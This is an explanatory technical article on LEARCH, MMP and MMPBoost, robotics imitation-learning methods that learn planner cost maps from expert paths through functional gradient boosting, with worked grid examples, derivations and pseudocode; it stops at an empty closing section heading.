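# LEARCH: Learning Planner Cost Functions by Functional Gradient Boosting

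## Learning a planner's costs from demonstrated paths

LEARCH, short for LEArning to seaRCH, is a family of machine-learning algorithms that learn from examples of good paths what cost a route planner should assign to each kind of ground. Nathan Ratliff, David Silver, J. Andrew Bagnell and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University between 2006 and 2010, mostly for robots such as the six-wheeled off-road vehicle Crusher and the four-legged LittleDog. An expert draws a path on a satellite image or drives the robot along one, and the algorithm adjusts the costs until the planner produces much the same path on its own. LEARCH is a form of imitation learning, in which a program learns a behaviour from demonstrations. The phrase "learning to search" also refers to a separate group of language-processing methods that build an output, such as a parse tree, one decision at a time.

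### Planner, features and costs

A planner is an algorithm, such as A* or Dijkstra's, that returns the cheapest path from a start to a goal. It needs a price for every piece of ground it might cross. Take a map of fifteen cells, on which a robot can move up, down, left or right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | road | road | road | road | road |
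| Middle row | start | bushes | bushes | bushes | goal |
| Bottom row | bushes | bushes | bushes | bushes | bushes |

Each cell has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing properties such as slope, colour and vegetation density. A cost function maps a feature vector to the cost of crossing that cell, and applying it to every cell produces the cost map that the planner uses. Suppose each road cell costs 1 and each bush cell costs 1.5. The straight path crosses three bush cells and costs 4.5, while the road path crosses five road cells and costs 5. These totals leave out the start and goal cells because every path includes them. The planner returns the path through the bushes because its total cost is lower.

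An expert driver takes the road instead. This demonstrated path implies that bushes cost more than 5/3 times as much as road. On another map, the road needs eight cells to get around the same three cells of bushes. There, the ratio must be above 8/3 if the expert stays on the road and below 8/3 if the expert cuts through.

Engineers have usually set such numbers by hand. According to Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, rough terrain often needs dozens of features per cell, and many, such as a blue tint, have no obvious bearing on risk. They add that testing a candidate cost function requires someone who knows both the perception system and the planner in detail to run the robot, in the field or in simulation, and that the work must be redone when a sensor is added or a feature changes. Ratliff, Silver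 and Bagnell report in *Learning to Search* (2009) that setting costs for satellite and aerial data took an engineer several days per site. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of a draft textbook on adaptive control, Crusher's costing code went through more changes and took more engineering effort than any other single piece of software. These accounts all come from one laboratory that was proposing an alternative, but they are plausible because nearly every other change to the robot forces a change to the costs.

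### Why copying single actions falls short

The obvious way to learn from an expert is to copy the expert's actions without learning a cost function. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system did this for driving in 1989, using a small neural network that mapped a camera image of the road to a steering angle. This approach has two weaknesses.

One problem is that errors compound. A learner that makes a small error leaves the middle of the road and then sees images unlike any in its training data, where it errs more often. *An Invitation to Imitation* explains that if the learner makes a mistake with probability ε on the expert's own data, the best general guarantee over T decisions is of order T²ε mistakes, rather than about Tε. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 decisions, Tε is one mistake, but T²ε is 100, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 decisions.

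The DAgger method can fix this weakness without a planner. The teacher labels the right action for situations that the learner itself runs into, and the learner trains on all the corrections collected so far. In a driving video game, plain copying failed three or four times a lap, while DAgger soon brought failures to nearly zero with the same number of examples.

DAgger does not fix the other weakness, short-sightedness. A drone trained with DAgger to fly between trees would sometimes dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next. On the small map above, the expert's first move is up, which brings it no closer to the goal. A learner could predict that move from the features of the start cell only if an engineer supplied a feature that encodes where the road leads, and computing that feature requires solving the planning problem.

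Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, compared action copying with their own method on a map built from laser range readings. They trained a classifier to predict which neighbouring cell the expert would enter next, from the local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths still matched the expert's poorly. This is unsurprising, because even at 85 per cent accuracy, if errors were independent, the classifier would get twenty moves in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time. Ratliff and his colleagues say that good features were difficult to engineer, so a classifier with better features might have done better.

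### Recovering the cost behind the behaviour

Optimal control computes the behaviour that minimises a given cost. Inverse optimal control starts from observed behaviour and finds a cost under which that behaviour is optimal. Rudolf Kalman posed and solved this problem for simple linear systems in 1964. Machine learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) quote Stuart Russell's 1998 definition: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Learning a cost is useful because a cost for crossing bushes still applies on a new map with a new goal, whereas a remembered path does not.

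Demonstrated paths do not determine the cost function, because many cost functions make the same path optimal, and a cost of zero everywhere makes every path optimal. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way around this for costs that are linear in the features. If the learner's path and the expert's path have the same total of every feature, they have the same total cost whatever the weights are. Ratliff and colleagues object that an expert is almost never optimal in the simplified world of the robot's planner. No single optimal path then matches the totals, and the random mixtures of policies that do match can behave very differently from one another. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed the ambiguity by choosing the most random distribution over paths that still matches the totals.

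Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich instead looked for costs that make the planner's path resemble the expert's, without assuming that the expert minimises anything.

### Maximum margin planning

Maximum margin planning (MMP), the 2006 method on which LEARCH builds, requires the demonstrated path to be cheaper than every other path by a margin that grows with how different the other path is. Its ingredients are these:

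- There are N demonstrations, numbered i, each on its own map. Gᵢ is the set of all paths from start to goal on map i.
- A vector μ represents a path by its visitation counts: for each cell, how often the path passes through it (0 or 1 in the simple case). μᵢ is the demonstrated path.
- Fᵢ is a matrix with one column per cell, and the column is that cell's feature vector. The product Fᵢμ adds up the feature vectors along the path.
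- The vector w holds one weight per feature, so that wᵀFᵢμ is the total cost of path μ. The superscript ᵀ means: multiply matching entries and add.
- The loss field lᵢ gives each cell a number, 0 on the demonstrated path and up to 1 away from it. lᵢᵀμ is then the loss of path μ. In the simplest version it is the number of cells on which μ leaves the demonstrated path.

The constraint, for every demonstration i and every path μ in Gᵢ, is

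wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ.

On the small map, the straight path has three cells off the road, so its loss is 3. If each road cell costs 1 and each bush cell costs 2, the planner already returns the road, which costs 5 in total against 6 for the straight path. But MMP requires the road to cost at least 3 less than the straight path, so the cost of a bush cell must rise to at least 8/3. A path with one cell off the road would only need to cost at least 1 more than the road. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss field, which rises gradually with distance from the demonstrated path, so that paths close to it have a small loss.

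The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map, so checking the constraints one by one is infeasible. If the inequality holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for every path, so only that path needs checking. The planner can find it by running on the cost map minus the loss field, which lowers the cost of cells away from the demonstrated path. This is called loss-augmented planning, and it makes the demonstrated path compete against paths with reduced costs during training. With road at 1 and bushes at 2, the augmented map lowers bushes to 1, and the planner goes back to the straight path at a cost of 3.

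Real demonstrations will not satisfy every constraint, so MMP allows each one to fall short by some amount and adds up the shortfalls. The objective to minimise is

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min over μ in Gᵢ of (wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracket is the cost of the demonstrated path minus the cost of the loss-augmented path. It is never negative, because the demonstrated path is one of the candidates and has zero loss. The last term is the squared length of the weight vector, scaled by the constant λ.

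Minimising this also lowers an upper bound on the loss of ν, the path the planner returns on the ordinary cost map, which is the loss that matters. Since ν costs no more than the demonstrated path, and the minimum in the bracket is no larger than wᵀFᵢν − lᵢᵀν, the bracket is at least lᵢᵀν.

The loss field rules out zero cost everywhere as a solution. Without it, w = 0 would satisfy every constraint, since each would become 0 ≤ 0. With it, the constraint for the straight path on the small map becomes 0 ≤ −3. Allowing shortfalls makes w = 0 feasible again but penalizes it, because every bracket then equals the largest loss of any path on its map.

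Scaling up all the costs can also satisfy the constraint without changing the planner's behavior. If road costs 1 and bushes cost 2, the costs of the two paths differ by 1. If road costs 3 and bushes cost 6, they differ by 3 and the constraint holds. The λ term discourages this by penalizing large weights.

To improve the weights, MMP compares feature totals. With μᵢ* for the loss-augmented path and α for a small step size, the update is

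w ← w − α [ (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) + λw ],

followed by a correction if any cost has become too small, because planners such as A* need positive costs. Features that the expert's path contains more of become cheaper, and features that the planned path contains more of become dearer.

Each cell on the small map has two features, a constant 1 and a vegetation density that is 0 on road and 1 in bushes. Starting weights of 1 and 0.5 reproduce the original costs of 1 for road and 1.5 for bushes. The feature totals are (5, 0) for the road and (3, 3) for the straight path. With α = 0.1 and λ omitted, each step lowers the first weight by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.3. After one step, road costs 0.8 and bushes cost 1.6, and the ordinary planner returns the road. The loss-augmented planner still returns the straight path, so learning continues for two more steps and stops with road at 0.4 and bushes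 at 1.8.

With those final costs, the planner would follow a road of up to thirteen cells to avoid the same three cells of bushes, though the expert had shown a willingness to drive only five. This extrapolation comes from the margin, and only more demonstrations can show whether it is correct.

Still, a planner can learn a good deal from a single path. In one of the 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues trained on one demonstrated path at a time, using features from a colour satellite image. Trained on a path that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a region it had not trained on, and trained on a path that kept under the trees, it kept to the trees.

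### The limits of a linear cost

In linear MMP, a cell's cost is a weighted sum of the features it is given. Suppose the only feature is the cell's brightness in a grey satellite image, and that trees have brightness 0.1, road 0.5 and bare rock 0.9. With or without a constant term, the cost of road is then exactly the average of the costs of trees and rock. At least one of them has a cost no higher than road's, so no choice of weights will make the planner prefer road to both. An engineer can fix this by adding a feature for the distance from 0.5, but only after noticing the problem.

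In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues call linearity arguably the most restrictive assumption in maximum margin planning (MMP), and report that choosing the features well took substantial effort. Kernel methods let a linear learner work implicitly in a much larger feature space, but they can be extremely demanding in memory and computation. In *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an overview of his early research with Bagnell and colleagues, Ratliff lists feature selection among the complaints that roboticists most often make about machine learning. Designing features by hand requires much of the labour that learning the costs was supposed to save.

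The other methods in the family try to learn the features too. MMPBoost, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, appeared in the same year as MMP and adds learned features to the linear cost. Ratliff, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Bagnell first tested a simpler version, which changes the logarithm of the cost, in their 2007 work on locomotion and manipulation. In June 2008 Silver, Bagnell and Stentz published *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, supported by more than 150 kilometres of autonomous driving. The paper by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell gave the full derivation of LEARCH in 2009, and Ratliff's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Search*, dates from May of that year. Also in 2009, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz extended the approach to data that Crusher's own sensors collect as it moves, in *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex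 Natural Terrain* and *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*. Their longer account of the Crusher work appeared in June 2010.

### Regression trees and boosting

MMPBoost and LEARCH both build a complicated function out of simple ones, often regression trees. A regression tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a number at the end of each branch. For example, a tree might output 4 if the brightness is below 0.3; otherwise, it outputs 1 if the brightness is below 0.7 and 7 if not. These outputs give grey road a lower cost than dark trees or bright rock. To fit a tree to data, a program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split with the smallest squared error when each side outputs the average of its target values. It then repeats the search within each side until the tree reaches a set size.

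Boosting combines many such weak learners, each too crude to do the job alone, into a weighted sum. Each new one is fitted to what the sum so far gets wrong. Say the right costs are 4 for trees, 1 for road and 7 for rock, and every weak learner is a tree with only one question:

- Begin with the average, 4, for everything. The errors still to correct are 0, −3 and +3.
- The best single question separates rock from the other two. It adds 3 to rock and takes 1.5 from the others, which gives 2.5, 2.5 and 7.
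- The next one separates trees from the other two, and the sum becomes 4, 1.75 and 6.25.

After two rounds, the largest error has fallen from 3 to 0.75, and the sum dips in the middle, which a straight line cannot do. In practice, people usually add only a fraction of each weak learner and run more rounds.

This recipe needs a list of right answers, and none exists for a planner's costs because the expert supplies only paths. Asking the expert for costs directly does not seem to help much. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues had a trainer mark regions of a map as low, medium or high cost and fitted a regression to the labels. The resulting maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse on them than on MMP's, even though the trainer knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps that MMP produced. The learner therefore has to work from the difference between the path the planner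 returns and the path the expert took. The functional gradient, the direction in which to change a whole function so that the objective rises fastest, turns that difference into numbers that a weak learner can fit.

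## How planner mistakes become a functional gradient

Suppose an expert drives around a field of grass to reach a goal on the far side. The demonstrated path crosses 6 road cells, and a shortcut through the field crosses 4 grass cells. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, so the planner takes the shortcut, which costs 4, over the demonstrated path, which costs 6. The shortcut stays near the road, where a smoothed loss field is low, so each of its cells has a loss of 0.25. The algorithm has to use this one mistake to change the cost function in a way that also helps on new maps.

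### The objective for any cost function

In their 2009 paper, Ratliff and colleagues replace linear MMP's weighted sum of features with an arbitrary cost function c. Write fᵢ(x) for the feature vector of cell x on map i, and μ(x) for the visitation count of x on path μ. The objective becomes

R[c] = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₓ c(fᵢ(x)) μᵢ(x) − min over μ in Gᵢ of Σₓ (c(fᵢ(x)) − lᵢ(x)) μ(x) ].

The square brackets in R[c] indicate that the input is a whole function. Each term of the sum over i is still an upper bound on the loss of the path that the ordinary planner returns, because the argument for the bound does not depend on the linear form of the cost.

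In the example, the demonstrated path costs 6. Each of the four shortcut cells costs 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on the augmented map, so the shortcut costs 3 and the objective is 6 − 3 = 3. The ordinary planner also takes the shortcut, whose loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1, below the objective's bound of 3.

Ratliff and colleagues drop the λ term of linear MMP and rely on stopping early instead. Each round adds one weak learner, so the number of rounds limits how complicated the cost function can become. Silver and colleagues keep a regularisation term in the objective, but in practice they control complexity by allowing only simple weak learners.

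The objective is convex in c. For any one map and alternative path μ, the cost of the demonstrated path minus the augmented cost of μ is an affine function of c, because it is a sum of values of c weighted by fixed visitation counts, plus a constant from the loss field. Subtracting the smallest augmented cost from the demonstrated path's cost gives the largest of these differences over all μ, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. Averaging over maps preserves convexity.

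On the grass map one can write the whole thing down. If road cells cost r and grass cells cost g, and no other route is competitive, then

R = max(0, 6r − 4g + 1).

The 0 comes from comparing the demonstrated path with itself, and the 1 is the shortcut's total loss. At r = g = 1 this gives 3, as above. It falls to 0 once 4g is at least 6r + 1, so for r = 1 grass must cost at least 1.75. A convex objective has no local minimum worse than the global one, so a series of small improvements can't get stuck at a poor local minimum, at least when the improvements can go in any direction.

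### From visits to a gradient

We can find the functional gradient by changing the cost of one feature vector at a time. Let d(f) be the number of times the demonstrated paths, over all maps, visit cells with feature vector f, and let p(f) be the same count for the loss-augmented paths. Suppose c(f) increases by a tiny amount ε and all other costs stay fixed. The total cost of the demonstrated paths then increases by ε d(f), and that of the loss-augmented paths by ε p(f). If ε is small enough, the loss-augmented paths still have the lowest loss-augmented cost on their maps, so the minimum in the objective also rises by ε p(f). The objective therefore changes by ε [d(f) − p(f)] / N.

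Collecting these rates over all feature vectors gives the functional gradient:

∇R[c] = (1/N) Σ_f [ d(f) − p(f) ] δ_f.

Here δ_f is a Dirac delta at f, an impulse that is zero everywhere else. Its inner product with any function (the integral of their product) is that function's value at f. Learning moves against the gradient, so it lowers the cost where the expert goes more often than the planner and raises it where the expert goes less often. On the grass map, the gradient is +6 at the feature vector of road and −4 at that of grass, which are the slopes of 6r − 4g + 1 in r and g.

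When two paths tie for the lowest cost on the augmented map, the objective has a kink there and no single slope. Either path gives a valid subgradient, which is the slope of one of the affine functions that meet at the kink, so the method can use whichever path the planner returns.

Linear MMP is a special case. The function that returns the j-th feature of any feature vector has an inner product with the functional gradient equal to the j-th feature's total on the demonstrated paths minus its total on the loss-augmented paths, divided by N. This is the j-th entry of the MMP update without the λ term. Silver and colleagues accordingly describe linear MMP as reducing the error in feature counts, and the functional version as reducing the error in visitation counts.

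With plain A* on a grid, counting is trivial, because a path visits each of its cells once. Other planners need more bookkeeping, and Ratliff and colleagues list several cases:

- An interpolating planner lets paths cut across cells at any angle. The count for a cell is then the distance travelled through it, anywhere from just above 0 to √2 cell widths.
- A planner that allows for the robot's width may charge each position the average cost of a window of cells around it. Each visit must then add to the counts of all the cells in the window.
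- If the planner charges the highest cost in the window instead, the count goes to the cell that has it. The objective is then no longer convex, because the cost of a path is no longer linear in c.
- Where actions have uncertain results, the planner returns a policy instead of a path, and the counts are expected numbers of visits.

A mistake in the counts trains the cost function for a planner that the robot does not have.

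### Why the raw gradient generalises to nothing

Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient directly from c would change the cost only at the exact feature vectors that one of the paths visited. Real features are measurements, and two patches of grass hardly ever have exactly the same brightness, slope and vegetation density. Raising the cost of the four grass cells on the shortcut would therefore send the planner one row over, to four other grass cells that still cost 1. Enough rounds might correct the training map cell by cell, but on a new map no cell would match any of the corrected feature vectors. Every cost would still be 1, and the planner would drive straight toward the goal. Silver and colleagues call this "an extreme form of overfitting".

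An impulse is not an ordinary function with a finite value at every point, so the gradient lies outside the space of functions that Ratliff and colleagues search. Grubb and Bagnell (2011), in *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, avoid this problem by defining the inner product of two functions as the average of their product over the data points. The gradient then becomes a list of numbers, one per data point. Two functions that agree on the data count as the same function, so the gradient has no defined value away from the data. Under either definition, the values for unseen terrain have to come from somewhere else.

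### Projection onto a weak learner

LEARCH fixes a set H of simple functions in advance, such as all regression trees with ten leaves. In each round, the weak learner picks the member h of H that agrees best with the downhill direction, which projects that direction onto H, and LEARCH moves the cost function c along h. A regression tree has an output for every possible feature vector, so a step along it also changes the cost of unseen terrain.

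What "agrees best" should mean follows from the effect of a small step. For a step of size α along h, the objective is, to a first approximation,

R[c + αh] ≈ R[c] − (α/N) Σ_f [ p(f) − d(f) ] h(f).

The best h maximizes the sum. The coefficient of h(f) in the sum is p(f) − d(f), the net count. Its sign is the label y(f) and its size is the weight v(f), so the sum equals Σ_f v(f) y(f) h(f).

If h can output only −1 or +1, each product y(f)h(f) is 1 where h matches the label and −1 where it does not. The weighted sum of these products equals the total weight minus twice the weight that h gets wrong, so maximising it means minimising the weighted classification error. Any off-the-shelf classifier that accepts weighted examples can do that. Mason, Bartlett and colleagues proved this equivalence for boosted classifiers in general in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*. Their algorithm, AnyBoost,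 stops when the weak learner returned has a sum of zero or less, because a small step along it would not lower the objective.

The rule breaks down for regression trees and linear functions, whose outputs can be any size. Doubling h doubles the sum, so there is no largest value. One remedy, which Grubb and Bagnell use, is to divide the sum by the length of h, so that only its direction counts. Ratliff and colleagues adapt another from the statistician Jerome Friedman and fit h by weighted least squares, minimising

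Σ_f v(f) [ y(f) − h(f) ]².

Since y(f)² is always 1, the square expands to 1 − 2y(f)h(f) + h(f)². Minimising the whole is therefore the same as maximising

Σ_f v(f) y(f) h(f) − ½ Σ_f v(f) h(f)².

The left-hand sum is the same as before. The other sum penalizes large outputs, most heavily where the net count is large. For a classifier with outputs of −1 and +1, the penalty is constant, so the two methods pick the same h.

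The penalty also fixes linear MMP's sensitivity to units. Suppose an engineer changes a vegetation height feature from metres to centimetres. The feature totals become 100 times larger, and so does the MMP update to the weight. Because that weight multiplies a feature that is also 100 times larger, the same step size changes the costs by 10,000 times as much, and height outweighs every other feature. With a linear weak learner fitted by least squares, the fitted weight becomes 100 times smaller, so h does not change.

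Friedman's original method fits h to the gradient values with equal weights. On the grass map, with one data point per kind of terrain, the targets would be −6 for road and +4 for grass. The version with labels and weights uses targets of −1 and +1, and uses the 6 and the 4 only to weight the errors. A tree fitted this way always outputs values between −1 and +1, however long the paths are.

### The loop, and one round on the grass map

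Put together, the method is short:

```
c(f) ← 1 for every feature vector f
repeat for a chosen number of rounds:
    D ← empty data set
    for each demonstration i = 1, ..., N:
        apply c to every cell of map i to get its cost map
        subtract the loss field lᵢ from the cost map
        run the planner on the result to get the path μᵢ*
        for each cell x on μᵢ*:
            add (features of x, label +1, weight μᵢ*(x)) to D
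        for each cell x on μᵢ:
            add (features of x, label −1, weight μᵢ(x)) to D
    fit a weak learner h to D
    change c by a small step along h
return c
```

In LEARCH itself, the last line of the loop adds a multiple of h to the log-cost, which keeps every cost positive. The rest of the loop is the same whether the step changes the cost or its logarithm. Ratliff and colleagues had already built the same kind of data set in 2006 for MMPBoost. Osa and colleagues describe LEARCH as training a classifier to tell the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits, then updating the costs and replanning. That is accurate, but the classifier only gives the direction of a small step, and the next round replaces its training data.

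LEARCH needs only the path that the planner returns, so a team can keep the planner it already has. Each round runs the planner once per demonstration, then does a single fit on the pooled data from all the maps. Pooling saves time, and it also means that a feature vector whose cost seems too low on one map and too high on another gets a single adjustment based on both.

For the grass map, let the only feature be vegetation density, 0 on the road and 0.6 on the grass. The first round produces this data set:

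| Terrain | Vegetation density | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| Grass | 0.6 | +1 | 4 |

A regression tree with two leaves fits it perfectly. The natural threshold is 0.3, halfway between the two densities, and the tree outputs −1 below it and +1 above.

A cell on another map might be full of waist-high bushes, with a density of 0.9. Neither path went near anything like it, but the tree outputs +1, so the cost of bushes will rise along with that of grass. The raw gradient could not generalize to such a cell, and here the generalization is probably right. But a cell of bare, jagged rock has a density of 0, so the tree outputs −1 and the cost of rock will fall as fast as that of road.

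The data cannot rule this out. If the cells also had a roughness feature, low on road and higher on grass, a tree that split on roughness would fit equally well, and it would raise the cost of rock. The choice between the two trees would depend on how the fitting program breaks ties. Later iterations will correct such an error only if some training map contains rock. If the cost of rock has become too low, the planner will cross rock where the expert did not, and the next data set will contain rock with a label of +1. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this part of a LEARCH iteration as generalising the modifications to the entire feature space, but the weak learner's guess about terrain missing from the data set can be wrong.

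### Cells that both paths cross

The published versions of LEARCH differ in how they treat cells that lie on both the demonstrated path and the loss-augmented path. The 2009 algorithm puts each such cell into the data set twice, with opposite labels. The 2010 algorithm by Silver and colleagues first subtracts the counts for each feature vector, drops the vectors whose counts cancel, then labels the rest by the sign of the difference and weights them by its size. Both versions have the same functional gradient and the same sum Σ [p(f) − d(f)] h(f), and they are equivalent when the weak learner outputs only −1 and +1.

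Under least squares they are not. With both labels kept, the squared error at a feature vector f is

p(f) [1 − h(f)]² + d(f) [1 + h(f)]² = constant − 2 [p(f) − d(f)] h(f) + [p(f) + d(f)] h(f)².

Subtracting the counts changes the coefficient of h(f)² from p(f) + d(f) to |p(f) − d(f)| and leaves the other terms in h unchanged. Keeping both labels therefore adds a penalty of 2 min(p(f), d(f)) h(f)², which pulls h(f) towards zero at feature vectors that both paths visit and has no effect elsewhere. If a leaf contains only f, its best output is (p(f) − d(f))/(p(f) + d(f)) with both labels kept, and +1 or −1 after subtracting.

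For example, suppose both routes on the grass map begin with the same 10 cells of weedy gravel, with a density of 0.2. The demonstrated path now costs 16 and the augmented shortcut 13, so the objective is still 3.

| Terrain | Density | Planned visits | Demonstrated visits | Data, both labels kept | Data, counts subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1, weight 6 | −1, weight 6 |
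| Gravel | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | +1, weight 10, and −1, weight 10 | none |
| Grass | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | +1, weight 4 | +1, weight 4 |

With the counts subtracted, the two-leaf tree is the same as before. Gravel falls below the threshold of 0.3, so its cost drops as fast as road's, although the expert and the planner agreed completely about gravel. With both labels kept, the best two-leaf tree separates road from the other two terrains. It outputs −1 for road and 4/24, about 0.17, for gravel and grass together. The cost of gravel then barely changes, but neither does the cost of grass, which most needs to rise. A three-leaf tree would fix this by outputting −1 for road, 0 for gravel and +1 for grass.

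Subtracting therefore makes faster progress on the current mistake (the sum that measures this progress is 10, against about 6.7 with both labels kept), while keeping both labels protects terrain that needs no correction. The difference grows as learning continues and the planner's and expert's paths overlap more. If the planner visits some terrain 101 times and the expert 100 times, a leaf for that terrain outputs about 0.005 with both labels kept and +1 after subtracting. So the 2009 version's updates shrink on their own as the planner nears agreement with the expert, while the 2010 version depends more on shrinking the step size.

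Subtraction cancels only identical feature vectors, which with continuous features come mostly from cells that both paths cross. Two similar stretches of road in different places remain in the data with opposite labels, and the weak learner averages them. *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (Hengel, 2020), a master's thesis that reimplements LEARCH, uses both conventions. It lists separate labels for its linear cost function. For its neural network, it adds up the +1 and −1 labels in each map cell and uses the net counts as targets.

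The 2010 preprint's first definition of the loss field is reversed, with 1 on the demonstrated path and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting that field would lower the cost of the demonstrated path, and learning would stop before there was any margin. The derivation requires the 2009 definition, with 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 elsewhere.

### Where the bad examples come from

Silver and colleagues cite two other projects, from 2006 and 2007, that learned from expert driving without a planner in the training loop. Both labeled the terrain under the vehicle as good and the undriven terrain beside it as bad, and relied on the classifier to tolerate the noise in those labels.

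On a road three lanes wide, with the expert in the middle lane, this gives asphalt two bad labels for every good one, even though the driver avoided the outer lanes only because a vehicle can't be in all three at once. LEARCH gives a place a +1 label only if the planner, using the current costs, would have gone there. If the planner's path runs down an outer lane, its asphalt has the same features as the expert's, so the counts cancel and the cost of asphalt doesn't change. The grass shortcut may lie far outside any strip beside the vehicle, but it still gets a +1 label because the planner chose it. Silver and colleagues distinguish places where the demonstrator explicitly chose not to drive from places that merely happened to be nearby.

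LEARCH's good labels also differ from those of a classifier trained on driven terrain. Suppose that every route to the goal fords the same stream. The classifier learns that streams are good. LEARCH leaves the cost of water unchanged, or nearly so, because the demonstrated and planned paths contain equal amounts of it, and the planner can still prefer a bridge on another map. LEARCH lowers costs along a demonstrated path only until the path wins by its margin, so some of the terrain along it may keep a high cost. The classifier's output is also unsuitable as a cost. It estimates whether the robot can cross a patch of ground, and Silver and colleagues point out that even an accurate estimate of this rarely translates directly into the right behaviour. The grass may be safe to cross, but the expert still preferred 6 cells of road to 4 of grass.

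LEARCH takes more computation than training a classifier once on fixed labels, because it has to plan again on every map in every round. Each change to the cost function changes the planned paths, which changes the training data for the next weak learner.

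## Boosted features added to a linear cost

MMPBoost, the 2006 forerunner of LEARCH, trains its weak learners on the same labelled cells as LEARCH. LEARCH adds a small multiple of each weak learner to the cost function (or its logarithm) and never changes that multiple afterwards. MMPBoost treats each weak learner as a new feature, like brightness or slope, and linear MMP sets its weight along with all the others.

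### One round of MMPBoost

Ratliff and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Fit linear MMP with the features available so far, which takes many small updates of the weights.
2. Run the loss-augmented planner on every map and label the cells of the two paths, as in LEARCH.
3. Train a classifier or a regression tree on these data, with the original features as its inputs.
4. Apply it to every cell of every map, and add its outputs as a new row of each feature matrix Fᵢ.

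The next round starts by refitting all the weights, old and new.

A linear cost failed earlier on terrain where trees have brightness 0.1, road 0.5 and rock 0.9. In this example, the expert drives over 6 cells of road, while one shortcut crosses 4 cells of trees and another crosses 4 cells of rock. Each shortcut has a total loss of 1. The starting features are a constant and the brightness, every cost must be at least 1, and λ is negligible.

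| | Trees | Road | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost after the first linear fit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the new feature | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cost after refitting | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The first fit cannot improve on a uniform cost. Since road must cost the average of the other two, raising the cost of rock by 1 adds 3 to the demonstrated path and nothing to the shortcut through the trees. At uniform costs the two shortcuts tie, and the planner returns one of them, say the one through the trees. The data then contain road and trees but no rock. A decision tree with one split divides the data at a brightness of 0.3 and gives rock the same output as road, which is wrong.

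Refitting corrects it. As the weight of the new feature rises, trees become expensive, and the planner switches to the rock. The following updates raise the weight on brightness until both shortcuts cost enough. One solution is

cost = 0.8125 + 1.875 × brightness + 0.75 × new feature,

which gives the last row of the table and brings the objective to zero. One learned feature was enough because the old brightness feature, useless alone, became useful beside it.

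Adding the weak learners directly to the cost also works here, but with steps of 0.1 the planner alternates between the two shortcuts, and each new learner partly undoes the last one. After six rounds, road has a cost of 0.4, trees and rock have a cost of 1, and the demonstrated path has a lower cost than the alternatives by the required margin.

### What refitting buys and what it costs

Refitting can shrink the weight of an early feature once later features serve the same purpose better. Direct addition leaves the early weak learner in the sum at its original size, so later weak learners have to cancel it. Refitting also makes the sign of a feature irrelevant, because linear MMP can give the feature a negative weight. Ratliff and colleagues label the demonstrated path −1 in their general description of the method and +1 in their discussion of the satellite-image experiment. With direct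 addition, reversing the labels would teach the planner to avoid roads.

The linear fit also keeps costs above a positive minimum, through MMP's correction step. A growing sum of trees has no such simple correction, and Ratliff and colleagues explained in 2009 that they had put linear MMP inside the boosting loop for this reason. The correction ensures the minimum only on the training maps, however, because a cell on a new map can have a combination of feature values that no training cell had, and its weighted sum can then fall below the minimum.

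MMPBoost takes more planning time than direct addition because it runs the planner on every map at each step of the linear fit, instead of once per round. The 2009 paper plots a linear MMP fit that ran for 300 iterations. If every fit took that long, ten rounds of MMPBoost would need 3,000 planner runs per map, compared with ten for direct addition. Starting each fit from the previous weights should reduce the number of runs, since only the new feature's weight is far from its final value. The feature matrices also grow by one row per round, so they take up more memory.

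### Roads in a grey image

In the first of the 2006 experiments, a person drew good paths between pairs of points on a greyscale overhead image. The features were the image itself, five copies blurred by different amounts, and a constant. The planner was A* on a grid with diagonal moves. Ratliff and colleagues trained on one region and tested on a separate one.

Linear MMP learned nearly uniform high costs, as it had on the three-terrain map, so the planner chose nearly straight paths. MMPBoost, using regression trees with ten leaves, matched the human paths much better. Its first learned feature was largely a road detector, although no roads had been labelled. MMPBoost also beat a version of linear MMP that used additional features the team had designed by hand for this imagery, which surprised them.

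These results come from one kind of image and one held-out region, and learned features turned out not to be the only fix. In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues tested linear MMP on another set of blurred grey images, and it again planned by distance alone. The linear form of their newer method, which exponentiates a weighted sum of the same features, produced good paths within six iterations. Exponentiation does not change which cells cost more than others, so some weighted sum of the blurred images must already have ranked the ground sensibly. In that test, at least, linear MMP failed because its costs varied too little, even though the features contained the information it needed.

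### Learning from a driver's next ten metres

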